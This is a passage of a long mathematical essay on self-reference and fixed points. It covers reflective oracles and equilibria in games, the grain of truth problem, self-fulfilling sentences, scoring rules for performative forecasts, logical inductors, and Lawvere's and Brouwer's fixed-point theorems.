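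This doesn't yet handle programs like D, which make the same oracle call twice. A player makes only one choice per game, so both calls would get the same answer. To supply independent answers, the construction adds B copies of each player and an auxiliary player for each copy. A copy earns 1 by matching its auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 by matching the original player when the copy doesn't. If the copy played 1 more often than the original, the auxiliary player would do best by always playing 0. The copy would then always play 0 too, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument shows that the copy can't play 1 less often, so in equilibrium the copy and the original play 1 with the same probability.

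For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players. For D, it has five, and in equilibrium the original player chooses 1 with probability 0.293, as before. Any method of finding Nash equilibria can therefore also find an oracle for a finite set of queries, at least approximately, since the exact probabilities may be irrational. But every game can also be turned into queries, so a fast general method for finding such oracles would find equilibria quickly too, and no fast general method for finding equilibria is known.

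### Approximating the oracle

The existence proof gives no way to calculate an oracle's answers to all queries. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can estimate the probability of each answer repeatedly, and its estimates converge to the true value. However, we can never tell how close the current estimate is.

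The program searches through tables of provisional odds. At stage k, a table covers the first k queries on a fixed list and gives odds in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a table, the search runs the programs in those queries for k steps. It makes each of the oracle's answers slightly less likely than in the table and counts the missing probability as no output. This underestimates how often each program returns 0 and how often it returns 1. If the table breaks one of the oracle's conditions even with these underestimates, the search rejects it. Otherwise it looks for a table for stage k + 1 that changes the earlier odds by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and backtracks if it can't find one.

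Suppose a table gives probability 0.6 to the oracle answering 1 to the liar program's query, and the test lowers each answer's probability by 0.01. The liar program then returns 0 with probability at least 0.59, so the oracle should always answer 0, and the search rejects the table. Only probabilities within 0.01 of 1/2 would pass.

Rounding the odds of a true reflective oracle to the nearest permitted values gives tables that pass every test, so the search can always continue. Each table has finitely many extensions, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often and eventually settles on one table for it. As k grows, the underestimates rise to the true probabilities, so the limit is reflective. Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive, but it still relies on the fixed-point theorem to guarantee that the search never runs out of tables.

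No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program X could estimate the probability that O(X, 1/2) is 1, with an error of less than 1/3, then return 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. X uses no randomness, so it always returns the same number, and the oracle must return that number with probability 1. The estimate is accurate enough to identify the number, so X returns the other one, which is a contradiction. The liar program avoids this because it receives only a random answer from the oracle and can't calculate the probability behind it.

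A program can ask the oracle about the oracle's own odds without bringing back the contradiction. Let N be a program that returns the answer to O(M, 1/2), and let M return the opposite of the answer to O(N, 1/2). If the oracle answers both queries with 0 and 1 equally often, both programs return 1 half the time and the oracle meets every condition.

Leike and colleagues also show that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide which programs halt. If one could, it could then calculate the odds of their limit-computable oracle to within 1/3, and the argument about X would apply again.

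### Players who learn about each other

So far, each agent has had access to its opponents' code. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who don't know one another's strategies but start with beliefs about them. They proved that the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player with beliefs about that class.

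In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one small class of strategies contains the best reply to any beliefs about which of its members the opponent is playing. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain day, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, the strategy that copies the opponent's last move.

The strategies that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle form a much larger class, which contains every computable strategy. A player can choose the best action with the oracle's help, as before, but she also needs to average over all the strategies in the class, and some of their programs may never halt. The oracle assigns the missing probability from these programs to actions. A program can then find the resulting probability to any accuracy by binary search over the thresholds it gives the oracle.

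Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. To solve it, they construct a strategy in the class that gives some weight to every other strategy in the class, and use it as each player's belief about the others. Suppose the players repeat a computable game forever, know their own payoffs, see all moves, act optimally on their beliefs and share one reflective oracle. Then, with probability 1, play eventually comes as close as we like to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the existence proof and the limit-computable search to programs with any finite number of possible outputs.

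The result can fail if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Match repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Differ always plays heads. Match wins two thirds of the rounds, and Differ could do better by playing the opposite of Match's pattern. But each player starts out strongly believing that if it leaves its routine, it will earn nothing from then on, so neither tries anything else.

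Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player draws one hypothesis at random from her current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this in an unknown computable game, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of the best reply tends to 1. The theorem assumes a shared reflective oracle, bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and a computable discount on future rewards. Wyeth and colleagues also require initial probabilities that add up to 1 and that a program can approximate to any accuracy, so that the sampling itself is computable with the oracle. If the players use the limit-computable oracle, their strategies are limit-computable too.

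Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that real people share an oracle. Different reflective oracles can give different answers about the same program. If one of the two drivers had an oracle that favoured the left and the other had one that favoured the right, each would be certain of passing safely, and they would crash. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of one mind, might come closer to sharing an oracle.

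### Is the randomness put in by hand?

The definition lets the oracle randomize at equality, exactly where a definite answer would fail, but it doesn't assume the solution because it doesn't set the probabilities. The program determines those, and they were 0.5 for the liar program, 0.2 when its threshold was 0.8, and 0.293 for D. In games, the payoffs determine them. If Match won $1.10 instead of $1 when both played heads, Differ's chance of heads would have to fall to about 0.476 to keep Match indifferent.

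The agents find their best actions without assuming a Nash equilibrium, but when two actions are equally good, an agent has no reason to choose heads with probability 1/2 rather than 9/10. It follows the oracle, whose odds happen to keep the opponent indifferent too. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, was therefore only partly right to describe the agents as reaching Nash equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)". Ordinary game theory also doesn't explain why an indifferent player should mix in the right proportions, and reflective oracles move this problem from the players to the oracle.

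The problem is worse for players who are still learning. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games whose payoffs change by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. Two actions then have exactly equal value with probability 0, so rational players almost never randomize. In Matching Pennies, players who don't randomize can't both predict each other and act sensibly on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They also argue that the oracle's answers about programs that never halt can affect the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection logically, but the equilibrium can then depend on the oracle's answers about programs that have no output.

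### Independent calls and correlated play

Separate oracle calls are independent, so agents who choose by calling the oracle also choose independently. If the two drivers each pick a side with probability 1/2, they crash half the time. A traffic signal that directed both to the same side would prevent this, even if the side were random, and would produce a correlated equilibrium. *Reflective Oracles* leads only to Nash equilibria, and a mixture of two reflective oracles need not be reflective. For example, mixing the left-keeping oracle with weight 0.7 and the right-keeping oracle with weight 0.3 makes each driver keep left with probability 0.7. But because the calls are independent, each driver would then do better by always keeping left.

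Independence can't simply be dropped. If Differ could repeat Match's call and be sure of getting the same answer, it could play the opposite and win every round. Match's method of choosing would no longer be the best available.

One reply is that the agents' environment is itself a program, so it can flip a coin and show both drivers the result. They can then ask the oracle separately about what to do after heads and after tails, and some reflective oracle makes both keep left after heads and right after tails. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* points out that in general a correlated equilibrium needs an impartial source that tells each player only their own part. An environment program can also provide such a source, but someone has to write it in.

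*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* builds the correlation into the oracle instead. The oracle draws a complete set of answers at random, so answers to different queries can depend on one another. Each answer that can occur must be correct given that it has occurred. For the drivers, one draw might make both keep left and another make both keep right. If a driver's answer is "left", the other driver is also keeping left, so "left" is correct. The post shows that these distributions over answers correspond exactly to correlated equilibria, and that any mixture of two of them is another. According to the follow-up post, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, the set of correlated equilibria also varies with a game's payoffs in the way Kakutani's theorem requires, so a further fixed-point argument can use it. This is not generally possible with Nash equilibria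 because they need not form a convex set.

The correlated version covers only a finite set of programs that provably halt, and no query may depend on its own answer. This rule excludes the liar program, and it has to, because the program always returns the opposite of the answer it gets, so either answer would be wrong. An ordinary reflective oracle can handle the liar program because its answers only have to be consistent with the program's overall probability of returning 1, which is one half.

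## Self-fulfilling sentences and claims about exact probabilities

The liar sentence has no consistent probability, but reversing its comparison gives a sentence with two. Let H be the sentence that is true exactly when its probability exceeds 1/2. A reasoner who gives H a probability of 1 makes it true, and one who gives it a probability of 0 makes it false, so both are right. The unrepaired jump map for H therefore has two fixed points, 0 and 1.

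### A sentence that confident belief makes true

The matching program calls O(H, 1/2) and returns the oracle's answer, so both give 1 with the same probability, q. If q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so q is 1. If q is below 1/2, it must always answer 0, so q is 0. If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, including 1/2. A reflective oracle can therefore make the program return 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

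The open-interval principle rules out every value of P(H) except the same three. If P(H) is above 1/2, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(H) exceeds 1/2, and therefore to H, so P(H) must be 1. If P(H) is below 1/2, P assigns probability 1 to H being false, so P(H) must be 0. If P(H) is exactly 1/2, P need only assign probability 1 to Pr(H) being within each positive rational distance of 1/2, and it can split its probability equally between the two sides of 1/2.

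H can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. The existence proof still works if we keep only the assignments that give H a chosen value, provided that each has a permitted update with that value. For 0 and 1, interpreting Pr as P itself makes H false or true as required. For 1/2, this interpretation makes H false, so we also need a theory in which H is true. For any finite list of the required open-interval statements, we can raise Pr(H) slightly above 1/2 without violating any of them. The compactness theorem says that a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset does, so there is a theory that satisfies all the required statements and contains H. An equal mixture of the two theories gives H a probability of 1/2.

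In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem implies that it is, because the theory proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true". *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) began as an attempt to analyse probabilistic truth-teller sentences such as H in the same way. But the natural probabilistic version of Löb's theorem fails for H, as it did for "0 = 1", because P can assign H probability 0.

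For a logical inductor, let hₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is above 50 cents. If the price is 70 cents, hₙ is true, and a trader can profit by buying it for less than a dollar. If the price is 30 cents, hₙ is false, and a trader can profit by selling it. The Introspection theorem implies that late prices must all be close to 0, 50 cents or a dollar. The price cannot be exactly 50 cents every day, because hₙ would always be false and a seller would gain 50 cents a share. If the prices stay near 50 cents, they have to fall on both sides of it in a way that no efficient trader can exploit.

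If an opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast exceeds 1/2, a forecaster who always says 1 is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration score of 0. So is a forecaster who always says 0.

### What decides between the answers

The theorems about logical inductors do not determine whether the price of hₙ is near 0, 1/2 or 1, or even whether it is near the same value every day. That depends on how the inductor is constructed. Suppose a market has only two traders, and the prover settles each hₙ before the next day. One trader buys two shares at every price, and the other sells one. Together they buy one share at every price, so the only fixed point is a price of 1. At that price hₙ is true, and neither trader gains or loses. If the first trader bought one share and the second sold two, the price would be 0 and hₙ would be false, and again neither would gain or lose.

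Unlike a trader who buys "1 + 1 = 3" at every price, these two traders never run out of money, so their losses can't correct the price. In the full market of Garrabrant and colleagues, the size of each trader's account depends on his place in a list, so the order of that list can affect whether hₙ is true. If the combined trades allow several prices, the sequence in which the market maker tries prices also matters.

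In an extreme case, a share pays whatever its own price is today. Every price is then a fixed point, and nobody can gain or lose by trading the share, so exploitability gives no reason to prefer one price over another.

A fixed-point theorem proves that a consistent answer exists, but doesn't determine which one holds when there are several, and some can be worse than others. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent who can take $5 or gamble on a liar sentence G with threshold 0.1, winning $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Since P(G) is 0.1, the gamble seems to be worth $9. But the agent judges it by the probability of G given that he gambles. If P gives gambling a probability of 0, the reflection principle requires only that Pr give it a probability below 1/n for every n. It doesn't limit the ratio of two such probabilities, so Pr can make G more likely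 than not, given that he gambles. The gamble then looks worse than $5 and he declines it, which is consistent with P giving gambling a probability of 0.

### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

The usual reward for accurate forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects the highest score if she reports what she believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this guarantee fails when forecasts affect outcomes, so the reward may not lead the forecaster to a fixed point.

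For example, under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of x scores 1 − 2(1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 − 2x² if it doesn't. Suppose the event then happens with probability 0.3 + 0.5x. The only fixed point is 0.6, where her expected score is 0.52. If she says 1, the event happens with probability 0.8, and her expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In general her expected score is 0.4 + 0.2x, so she maximizes it by saying 1, even though she knows the true probability will be only 0.8.

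She gains because an event with a chance near 0 or 1 is easier to predict. At a fixed point, a small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy, but it can push the event's chance towards an extreme. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report maximizes the expected score when forecasts have no effect), Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the only fixed point isn't the best report. They also prove that if the reaction is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, a fixed point strictly between the extremes is almost never the best report. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and linear reactions, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.1.

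Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example of a bank run with three fixed points. If a newspaper forecasts a run with probability x, a run happens with probability

x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.82. But a newspaper that calls a bank run certain causes one with probability 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.892, the highest available. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and bad for the bank.

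For events with two outcomes, if we know a limit on how steeply the outcome's probability responds to the report, we can design a scoring rule that makes the best report as accurate as we like. However, this rule may penalise an error near one probability exponentially more than the same error near another, and it still favours the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy.

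A forecaster who instead reports the chance produced by her last forecast, like the pollster who published the last result, does approach a fixed point in the bank example. If she starts at 0.5, her next forecast is 0.476 and later ones fall toward 0.1, while if she starts at 0.7, her next forecast is 0.718 and later ones rise toward 0.9. Her reports become honest in the limit, but her first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

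The liar sentence creates the same incentive. A forecaster scored by the quadratic rule on a liar sentence with threshold 0.8 would report slightly less than 0.8, which makes the sentence true and gives her a score of almost 0.92. If she reported 0.8 and a random device made the sentence true with that probability, her expected score would be only 0.68.

### A sentence about falling short of certainty

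Let U be the sentence that is true exactly when its probability is below 1. Suppose P(U) is below 1. Then P(U) lies in the open interval from −1 to 1, so by the reflection principle P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(U) is below 1. That statement is equivalent to U, so P(U) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore P(U) is 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(U) is below 1, although P(U) is exactly 1. With the liar sentence at threshold 0.8, P assigned a false claim about itself a probability of only 0.8. A bettor could exploit P's certainty here, because a ticket against U is free at P's prices and would pay out if a judge settled it by the actual value of P(U).

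As with the liar, the shortfall is infinitesimal, but here it occurs with probability 1. So U alone shows that standard theories have a total probability of 0, with no need for a series of liar sentences whose thresholds approach 1.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* worried that the system could repeat the argument for P(U) = 1 and so refute U, a sentence of which it is certain. Christiano replied that we can prove P(U) = 1 but the system can't. The argument uses the reflection principle as a general rule, while P is certain only of the particular open-interval statements that the principle supplies. One instance of the rule, stated inside the language, already fails:

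if −1 < Pr(U) < 1, then Pr("−1 < Pr(U) < 1") = 1.

P assigns probability 1 to the condition. If P also assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities, it must assign probability 0 to the conclusion, which would make Pr(U) equal to 1. P then assigns probability 0 to this instance. Taylor's theorem showed that P must assign probability 0 to the conjunction of the whole inner principle and the coherence of Pr, and U identifies one instance that is enough to force this.

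The matching program W calls O(W, 1) and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle ever answered 1, W would return 1 with probability below 1, and the oracle would then have to answer 0 every time. So the oracle must always answer 0, and W returns 1 with certainty. W's probability of returning 1 therefore equals the threshold, where the definition allows the oracle any answer, including 0. That answer is literally correct, since W does not return 1 with probability above 1, but W is written as if 0 meant that the probability is below 1, when it is exactly 1.

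A forecaster can easily keep her calibration score near 0 against an opponent who makes it rain exactly when her forecast is below 1. If she always says 0.999, it rains every day and her score is 0.001, even with sharp bins. If she says 1 − 1/t on day t, her score is about 0.0075 after a thousand days and tends to 0. If the opponent instead makes it rain exactly when her forecast is below some p between 0 and 1, he can keep her score at or above the smaller of p and 1 − p. He does the most damage when p = 1/2, and the bound is zero when p = 1.

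The Paradox Resistance theorem gives the limiting prices of liar sentences only for thresholds p strictly between 0 and 1, but half of its proof still works at 1. Let uₙ be true exactly when its price on day n is below 1. The trader who buys p − x shares at each price x below p still never loses when p is 1, so the price of uₙ converges to 1. The proof needs no second trader to push prices down, because no price can exceed 1.

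These theorems don't determine whether the price ever equals 1. On any day when it does, the market assigns probability 1 to a false sentence. Because the average price tends to 1, Recurring Unbiasedness requires the share of true sentences to come arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. So this error can happen occasionally, but the share of days on which it happens can't stay above a fixed positive level from some point on.

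### Trying to rebuild the liar

These answers all depend on what happens exactly at a threshold, so we might try to restore the paradox with a sentence or program that detects an exact value and then does the opposite of what that value requires.

In forecasting, the opponent can already do this because he sees the exact forecast. He can defeat any deterministic forecaster judged by sharp bins, but such a forecaster can still pass tests that depend continuously on the forecast.

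The language of Christiano's logic can state exact facts about probabilities, but P is often wrong about them. For the liar sentence L with threshold 0.8, and for U, it gives these probabilities:

| Claim | True if Pr means P? | Probability under P |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(L) < 0.8 | No | 0.8 |
| Pr(L) = 0.8 | Yes | At most 0.2 |
| Pr(U) < 1 | No | 1 |
| Pr(U) = 1 | Yes | 0 |

Changing "below 0.8" to "at most 0.8" in the definition of L doesn't help. By the same argument, P(L) must still be 0.8, even though the new sentence is true when P(L) has that value.

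The errors in the table are infinitesimal, but a device that acted on an exact comparison could make them visible. Suppose a machine with access to P switches on a lamp exactly when P(U) = 1. The lamp comes on, but if T describes the machine in terms of Pr, P assigns probability 1 to the lamp staying off. If the machine instead switches on the lamp whenever P(U) exceeds 0.999, P correctly predicts that it comes on. No program can compute P, so neither machine could be an ordinary computer. Still, the example supports Christiano's policy of never relying on exact comparisons.

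A logical inductor writes its prices out as fractions, so a sentence can refer to an exact price and the prover can eventually check it. For each day n, suppose a sentence is true if and only if its price that day is exactly 1/2. A trader who sells only when the price differs from 1/2 always sells a false sentence, and the size of his order can vary continuously with the price. His trades force the price towards 0 or 1/2. But if the price were exactly 1/2 every day, a buyer would gain 50 cents a share. A trader could rule out 1/2 and every price near it only by buying at exactly 1/2 and selling at all nearby prices, which is impossible with a continuous order.

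A program with a reflective oracle can sometimes detect that a probability exactly equals a threshold, and act on it. Suppose a program halts with probability 1. If its probability of returning 1 is not 1/2, the oracle always gives the same answer when asked whether that probability is above 1/2. Two different answers therefore prove that the probability is exactly 1/2.

Suppose a program asks the oracle about itself ten times. It returns 0 if all the answers are 1, and otherwise returns 1. It therefore always returns 1 when it has proof that its probability of returning 1 is exactly 1/2. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q¹⁰. This must equal 1/2, so q is about 0.933. The program gets this proof about half the time, yet overall it still returns 1 exactly half the time.

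More calls would not break this balance. With any fixed limit on the number of calls, the probability of returning 1 is a polynomial in q and therefore continuous. If the program returns 1 when every answer is 0, and 0 when every answer is 1, this probability is 1 at q = 0 and 0 at q = 1, so it must equal 1/2 at some q in between.

A program could instead keep querying the oracle until it had received both answers, and only then return 1. If the oracle answered at random, the program would eventually halt and return 1 with certainty, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, not at random. But if the oracle always gives the same answer, the program never halts. The extended definition allows any answer about a program that never halts, so the oracle can give the same answer every time.

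## Whether these are one escape or several

Calibrated forecasting, logical induction, the reflection principle and reflective oracles look so similar that we might call them one solution applied four times. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Each paradox comes from a map that sends no value to itself.
2. Each theory replaces this map with one to which a fixed-point theorem applies.
3. The replacement always works by removing a jump.

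The liar sentence, the liar program and the opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2 all give the same jump map, which has no fixed point when the threshold is strictly between 0 and 1.

Only the reflection principle and reflective oracles replace the jump map, because they permit every value at the threshold. Logical induction and forecasting with continuous tests leave it unchanged and use a fixed point of a different map, which adjusts prices to a bettor's trades. That fixed point need not be a correct probability.

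| Theory | Space | Map | What is smoothed or left open | Theorem | Meaning of an intermediate probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forecasts | Odds over a grid of forecasts | Each side's odds to the other's best replies | The forecast, which the opponent can't see in advance | Minimax | How often it rains on days with that forecast |
| Continuous tests | Forecasts from 0 to 1 | Forecast plus the sceptic's stake, clipped | The tests | Intermediate value theorem or Brouwer | How often it rains after similar forecasts |
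| Logical induction | Prices of finitely many sentences | Prices plus trades, clipped | The traders' orders | Brouwer | A price that no efficient trader can exploit |
| Reflection principle | Coherent probabilities for all sentences | P to every Q that is certain of the open-interval facts about P | Claims about exact probabilities | Kakutani, in infinite dimensions | Unresolved belief about which complete theory holds |
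| Reflective oracles | Odds for every query and every program | Odds to their permitted updates | The oracle's answer at equality | Kakutani, in infinite dimensions | The chance that a program returns 1 |

### Steep slopes and filled jumps

The two repairs of the jump map, sloping it and filling it in, are more closely related than the table suggests. Arrigo Cellina proved in 1969 that continuous maps can approximate any set-valued map covered by Kakutani's theorem. For any positive distance, however small, some continuous map's graph stays within that distance of the set-valued map's graph.

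To build such a map, we choose closely spaced sample points and pick one permitted value at each. Between the sample points, we average these values with weights that vary continuously. Vovk used the same kind of average to make sharp tests continuous. The permitted sets must be convex, because otherwise an average of permitted values could be far from every permitted value.

Kakutani's theorem then follows from Brouwer's.

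1. For each n, take a continuous map whose graph lies within 1/n of the set-valued map's graph. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point xₙ.
2. The point (xₙ, xₙ) is therefore within 1/n of the set-valued map's graph.
3. Because the space is compact, some subsequence of the xₙ converges to a point x.
4. Because the graph is closed, it contains (x, x), so x belongs to its own permitted set.

For the jump map with threshold 0.8, suppose the sample points are a tenth apart. The only permitted value at 0.7 is 1, and at 0.8 we pick 0. The approximating line falls from 1 to 0 between these points, and its fixed point is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.727. With sample points a hundredth apart the fixed point is about 0.792, and with sample points a thousandth apart it is about 0.799. These fixed points approach 0.8, which is a fixed point of the filled jump. If we leave the jump unfilled, they still approach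 0.8, but the limit is not a fixed point because the unfilled map sends 0.8 to 0.

We need the limit of the graphs, not of the values at each point. If we centre each line on the threshold, its value at 0.8 is 1/2 however steep it is. The values then converge to 1 below 0.8, 1/2 at 0.8 and 0 above it, and that map has no fixed point either. The limit of the graphs includes the whole vertical segment at 0.8, which meets the diagonal.

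Reflective oracles also arise as limits of steeper and steeper slopes. Suppose an oracle has limited precision, so that its probability of answering 1 rises linearly from 0 to 1 as a program's probability of returning 1 goes from p − δ/2 to p + δ/2. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* gives the space of possible oracles one coordinate for each query and one for each program. The limited-precision rule is a continuous map on this space, so it has a fixed point by the infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem. At this fixed point, the liar program with threshold 0.8 returns 1 with the same probability that the sloping line gave the liar sentence. As δ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these fixed points converges to a reflective oracle.

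The two repairs are equivalent for proving existence but not for computation, because a market with rational prices works with continuous traders but not with a set-valued trader whose threshold is irrational.

### Continuity is not enough

The ancient liar, "this sentence is false", involves only the truth values 0 and 1 and a map that swaps them. The swap has no fixed point, but it is already continuous, as is every map on two isolated points. The space lacks convexity. If we fill the gap between 0 and 1 with probabilities, the swap becomes the map from x to 1 − x, which has the fixed point 1/2. A jump appears only when a sentence compares its probability with a threshold. Saying that these theories work by removing a jump therefore leaves out the earlier step from truth values to probabilities.

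A circle has the same defect. Suppose a forecaster predicts the direction of the wind, and an opponent always makes it blow from the opposite direction. A small change in the forecast produces an equally small change in the wind, yet every forecast is wrong by 180 degrees. If forecasts may also be points inside the circle, which represent averages of directions, the opponent's half turn leaves the centre fixed. The centre represents, for example, equal chances of a north wind and a south wind. It is not itself a direction, just as 1/2 is not a truth value.

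Compactness matters as much, since even a continuous map can lack a fixed point if the only candidate is a missing endpoint.

In logic, relying on compactness means losing the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, points out that the construction of Christiano and his colleagues badly fails this condition. It gives probability 1 to the claim that some number has a certain property but, for every n, probability 0 to the claim that any of the first n numbers has it. The button that nobody presses is an example.

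We can't simply leave such assignments out of the space. Let Pₙ assign probability 1 to someone pressing the button on day n and on no other day. Each Pₙ satisfies the condition, but their limit assigns probability 1 to a press on some day and probability 0 to a press on any particular day. So the assignments that satisfy the condition don't form a compact set, and Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to them.

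### A bettor who sees the exact number

The theories differ most in where they give up precision. Suppose a bettor learns the exact probability that each theory assigns to a liar with threshold 1/2. He may then buy or sell one ticket at that price, and a judge settles the bet by the facts.

- Against a logical inductor, or a forecaster who passes every continuous test, he buys below 1/2 and sells otherwise, and gains at least 1/2 every day.
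- Against Christiano's P, he sells a ticket for 1/2 that is worthless, because the liar sentence is false by P's actual values.
- With a reflective oracle, a ticket on the liar program at 1/2 is fairly priced, and he expects to gain nothing unless he sees the oracle's answer first.

The solutions differ, although similar theorems prove that each one exists. Only the reflective oracle gives a prediction that is still correct after it has affected the event, which is the sense of correctness we began with. It does this by making the event itself random. In forecasting and logical induction, the event still switches at an exact threshold, and the theory excludes the tests and traders that could exploit it. The reflection principle also keeps the threshold, but requires P to be accurate about its own probabilities only to within open intervals.

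### Lawvere's theorem

The paradoxes may have more in common than their solutions do. In 1969 William Lawvere published a theorem that covers most diagonal arguments. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, explains it with a table whose rows and columns have the same labels. Let E(r, x) be the entry in row r and column x, and suppose that every function from labels to entries appears as some row. For any map g from entries to entries, applying g to the diagonal gives g(E(x, x)), which is a function of the label x. Some row a must therefore satisfy E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

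We usually use the theorem in reverse. One of Higuchi's examples is a table with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The diagonal is (0, 0), and swapping its values gives (1, 1), which is not a row. Because the swap has no fixed point, no table of 0s and 1s can contain every row, whatever its size. This is Cantor's proof that a set has more subsets than members. In ordinary set theory, a complete table is possible only if its entries can take just one value.

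Allowing entries between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the contradiction if we allow every function, because the jump map has no fixed point. But the contradiction disappears if the rows only have to include the continuous functions and g must be continuous too. The diagonal argument then proves only that g has a fixed point, which is true of every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, sorts fixed-point theorems into two clusters. Lawvere's cluster includes the diagonal lemma and the proofs of Cantor's, Gödel's and Löb's theorems. Brouwer's cluster includes Kakutani's theorem and the intermediate value theorem, and is used to prove the existence of Nash equilibria, logical inductors and reflective oracles. Work on self-referential probability in logic needs both clusters, since the diagonal lemma constructs the liar sentence and a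 theorem from Brouwer's cluster gives it a probability.

### Garrabrant's question

Garrabrant asked whether some space X has a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. He thinks of the points of X as agents. Each agent observes another agent and then takes an action with some probability, so its policy is a function from X to [0, 1]. The map would give similar agents similar policies, and every continuous policy would belong to some agent. Such a space would provide a complete table for continuous functions, and Lawvere's theorem would then prove Brouwer's theorem in one dimension.

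Cantor's argument doesn't rule this out, but it would if we replaced [0, 1] with a circle, because a rotation is continuous and has no fixed point. Garrabrant also credits Sam Eisenstat with a proof that the map can't be a homeomorphism, meaning a one-to-one match that is continuous in both directions. Such a match would let us choose a fixed point for every continuous map of [0, 1] in a way that varied continuously with the map. No such choice exists, as we can see from the map that adds t to each number and clips the result to [0, 1]. Its only fixed point is 1 when t is slightly above 0, and 0 when t is slightly below 0, so the chosen fixed point has to jump as t passes through 0.

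A commenter objected that continuous policies rule out good play in Matching Pennies, where the best reply switches abruptly when the opponent's chance of heads passes 1/2.

In the same comments, David Simmons proved that X can't be a locally compact Polish space, a class that includes the line, the plane and other finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces. He argued that an agent can't tell others apart finely enough to carry out every policy. In a simplified version of his example, each agent is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and its yes-or-no policy depends on the first ten digits of the agent it meets. Those digits can take 1,024 forms, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, and specifying one takes 1,024 digits of the agent's own string, far more than the ten it reads of another agent's.

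McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims to prove from the standard axioms of set theory that no such space exists. One step of the proof seems to fail. McCallum claims to construct a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself that has no fixed point in a model of RCA₀, a weak theory in which, roughly, only computable objects have to exist. But RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, so every such map has a fixed point in the model. If we keep halving the interval, either some midpoint is a fixed point, or a program can work out which half to keep each time and so compute one. The step may be repairable, because continuous maps from a square to itself can lack fixed points in such a model. Higuchi's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, reports the result without reproducing the proof. Garrabrant's question therefore still seems open.

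McCallum also derives Brouwer's theorem from a generalization of Lawvere's in which the agents form one set with two notions of closeness. This result is weaker than what Garrabrant asked for, because a change to an agent can be small under one notion and large under the other.

Researchers have answered related questions positively. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) replaces continuity with computability. Given a reflective oracle, one program's table contains every function into [0, 1] that programs with that oracle can compute. The main difficulty is that some programs never halt. The post uses a binary search with the oracle to convert these into programs that halt, without changing the output probabilities of programs that already do.

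In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) construct a topos, which is a mathematical universe with its own logic. In this topos, a statement need not be either true or false, and a single list indexed by the natural numbers can contain every infinite sequence of numbers in [0, 1]. Each such sequence is a function from the natural numbers to [0, 1], so the list is a complete table, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's.

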